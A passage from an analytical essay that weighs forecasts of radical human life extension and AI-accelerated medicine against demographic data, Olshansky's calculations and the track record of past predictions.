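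Curing diseases one at a time would extend life less than most people expect. Olshansky writes in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that a cure for cancer would add about three years to life expectancy and a cure for heart disease about four and a half. Curing all fatal diseases would raise it only to about 90, because aging would still make people frail. Amodei's list includes both the end of most cancer and a lifespan of 150, but ending most cancer would bring that lifespan hardly any closer.

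These calculations reveal little about the potential of aging drugs, because the table assumes that death rates fall by the same proportion at every age. A drug that stopped the yearly rise in the risk of death could lengthen life greatly without changing the risk at 50. Aubrey de Grey, who heads a foundation for rejuvenation research, accepts the data but objects that the paper's title calls breakthroughs implausible without giving a reason. His criticism of the title is fair, but the paper states that its limits do not rule out treatments that target aging, and Olshansky supports research on them.

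*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that gains in life expectancy must slow as people live longer. The study covers 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019 and compares the 10% with the highest life expectancy to the rest. The table gives the yearly gain in days.

| | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
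| Men, longest-lived regions | 90 | 77 |
| Men, average region | 101 | 65 |
| Women, longest-lived regions | 60 | 44 |
| Women, average region | 72 | 40 |

In the leading regions, gains in life expectancy held roughly steady for men but fell by more than a quarter for women, although Bonnet and colleagues call the gains there remarkably stable. Even the men's gain of 77 days a year is below the roughly 110 that Olshansky's team counts as radical life extension. Still, if life expectancy were already close to a fixed limit, one would expect gains to slow most in the leading regions, and they slowed least there.

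The European figures also show a problem with Amodei's reasoning. At the pace of the leading regions in the 2010s, another hundred years of progress would add 21 years to life expectancy for men and 12 for women. If AI compressed that century of progress into a decade, life expectancy would reach about 100, not 150. Doubling it would require a kind of progress that medicine hasn't yet made, in addition to faster progress of the existing kind.

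### Dates and interests

De Grey popularised the idea that the first treatments for aging would not have to be perfect, because they could keep people alive and healthy until better ones arrived. The title of de Grey (2004), *Escape Velocity*, refers to the point at which treatments add years to people's remaining lives faster than the years go by.

Under the eight-year rule, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8% a year to cancel out the effect of growing older. The gains in Europe's leading regions correspond to falls of roughly 1% a year for women and 2% for men. Escape velocity therefore requires progress five to eight times as fast, so a tenfold acceleration would be enough while it lasted.

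The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s, while de Grey puts the chance of reaching it by 2036 at 50%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has forecast something close to the end of disease. The table compares their dates with those of more cautious forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2025 | AI could help end disease within about a decade | AI could cut drug design from years to months or weeks | Also runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs |
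| Kurzweil, 2024 | Escape velocity in the early 2030s | Computing grows exponentially, and simulation will replace slow trials | Has sold longevity books and supplements |
| De Grey, 2021 | 50% chance of escape velocity by 2036 | Repairing the body's damage buys time for better repairs | Raises money for rejuvenation research |
| Zhavoronkov, 2026 | A decade to prove that rentosertib slows aging | Experience of running its trials | Would profit from an earlier date |
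| Austad, 2024 | A breakthrough against aging, probably by mid-century | Biologists can already slow aging in animals | Has bet that someone born by 2000 will reach 150 |
| Olshansky, 2024 | No radical life extension this century unless treatments slow aging | The required fall in death rates | Took the other side of Austad's bet |

Most of the disagreement is about human testing. Hassabis bases his date on drug design, but that takes up a minority of a drug's timeline, so it doesn't support the date. If he is right about disease but aging continues as before, Olshansky's calculation suggests a life expectancy of about 90. Kurzweil does address testing, but the simulations he relies on would need data on human aging that nobody has. Zhavoronkov and Austad, who have the most direct experience of testing drugs against aging, both give later dates than Kurzweil.

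In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They give no date for medicine. The twelve-year effort to have regulators accept bone density and the TAME trial's long wait for funding both fit their view. Their argument is weaker for lifespan itself, because even perfect institutions would have to wait for a slow-acting drug to show its effect. They also urge reform, so they evidently think the pace of institutions can change.

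### How earlier forecasts fared

Predictions about longevity have been both too high and too low. In 1928, the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the ceiling on life expectancy at about 65 years, which women in New Zealand had already passed. Later experts proposed higher ceilings, and populations passed many of those too.

Olshansky's predicted limit has held up better. In 1990, he and his colleagues predicted that life expectancy would level off at around 85 (88 for women and 82 for men). In 2024 it was about 87 for Japanese women and 81 for Japanese men, and Hong Kong was only slightly above 85 overall. Haycock reports that in 2001 they calculated that France would reach 85 in 2033 and Japan in 2035 if recent trends continued. Japan is close to that path, but France was at about 83 in 2024 and will probably reach 85 later than 2033.

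*In Methuselah's Mould* (2004) reported the demographer James Vaupel's forecast that life expectancy would keep rising by 2.5 years a decade and could reach 100 in six decades. At that rate, Japanese women's life expectancy would have risen from about 85 to 90 by 2024, but it rose by only about two years. Vaupel based his forecast on more than 160 years of steady data, so a long, smooth trend is weaker evidence than Amodei's reliance on one suggests.

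Forecasts of breakthroughs have done worse. In 2005, de Grey thought that within ten years, scientists with enough money could keep two-year-old mice alive for three more years, when they would normally live for one. He gave even odds of similar success in people 15 years after that, around 2030. Nobody has yet done it in mice, but the forecast is hard to score because de Grey can reply that the money never came. In January 2025, Hassabis said that Isomorphic hoped to have drugs in human trials by the end of that year, but it missed that date.

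Forecasts about AI have often underestimated progress, whereas forecasts about longevity have been too optimistic. In 2021, forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, and it solved 50%. The poor record of longevity forecasts is therefore a good reason to doubt predicted dates for a proven aging drug, but it doesn't justify doubting that powerful AI will arrive soon.

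Scientists know which parts of their work are slow today, so surveys of them are useful evidence about present bottlenecks. But they have no experience of a working aging drug or of AI that surpasses them in most fields, and surveying more of them wouldn't change that. De Grey's goal of tripling the remaining life of two-year-old mice would be a better test. If treatments can produce escape velocity in people by the early 2030s, some combination of them should be able to achieve this in mice, and an experiment begun in early 2027 would show it by about 2030.
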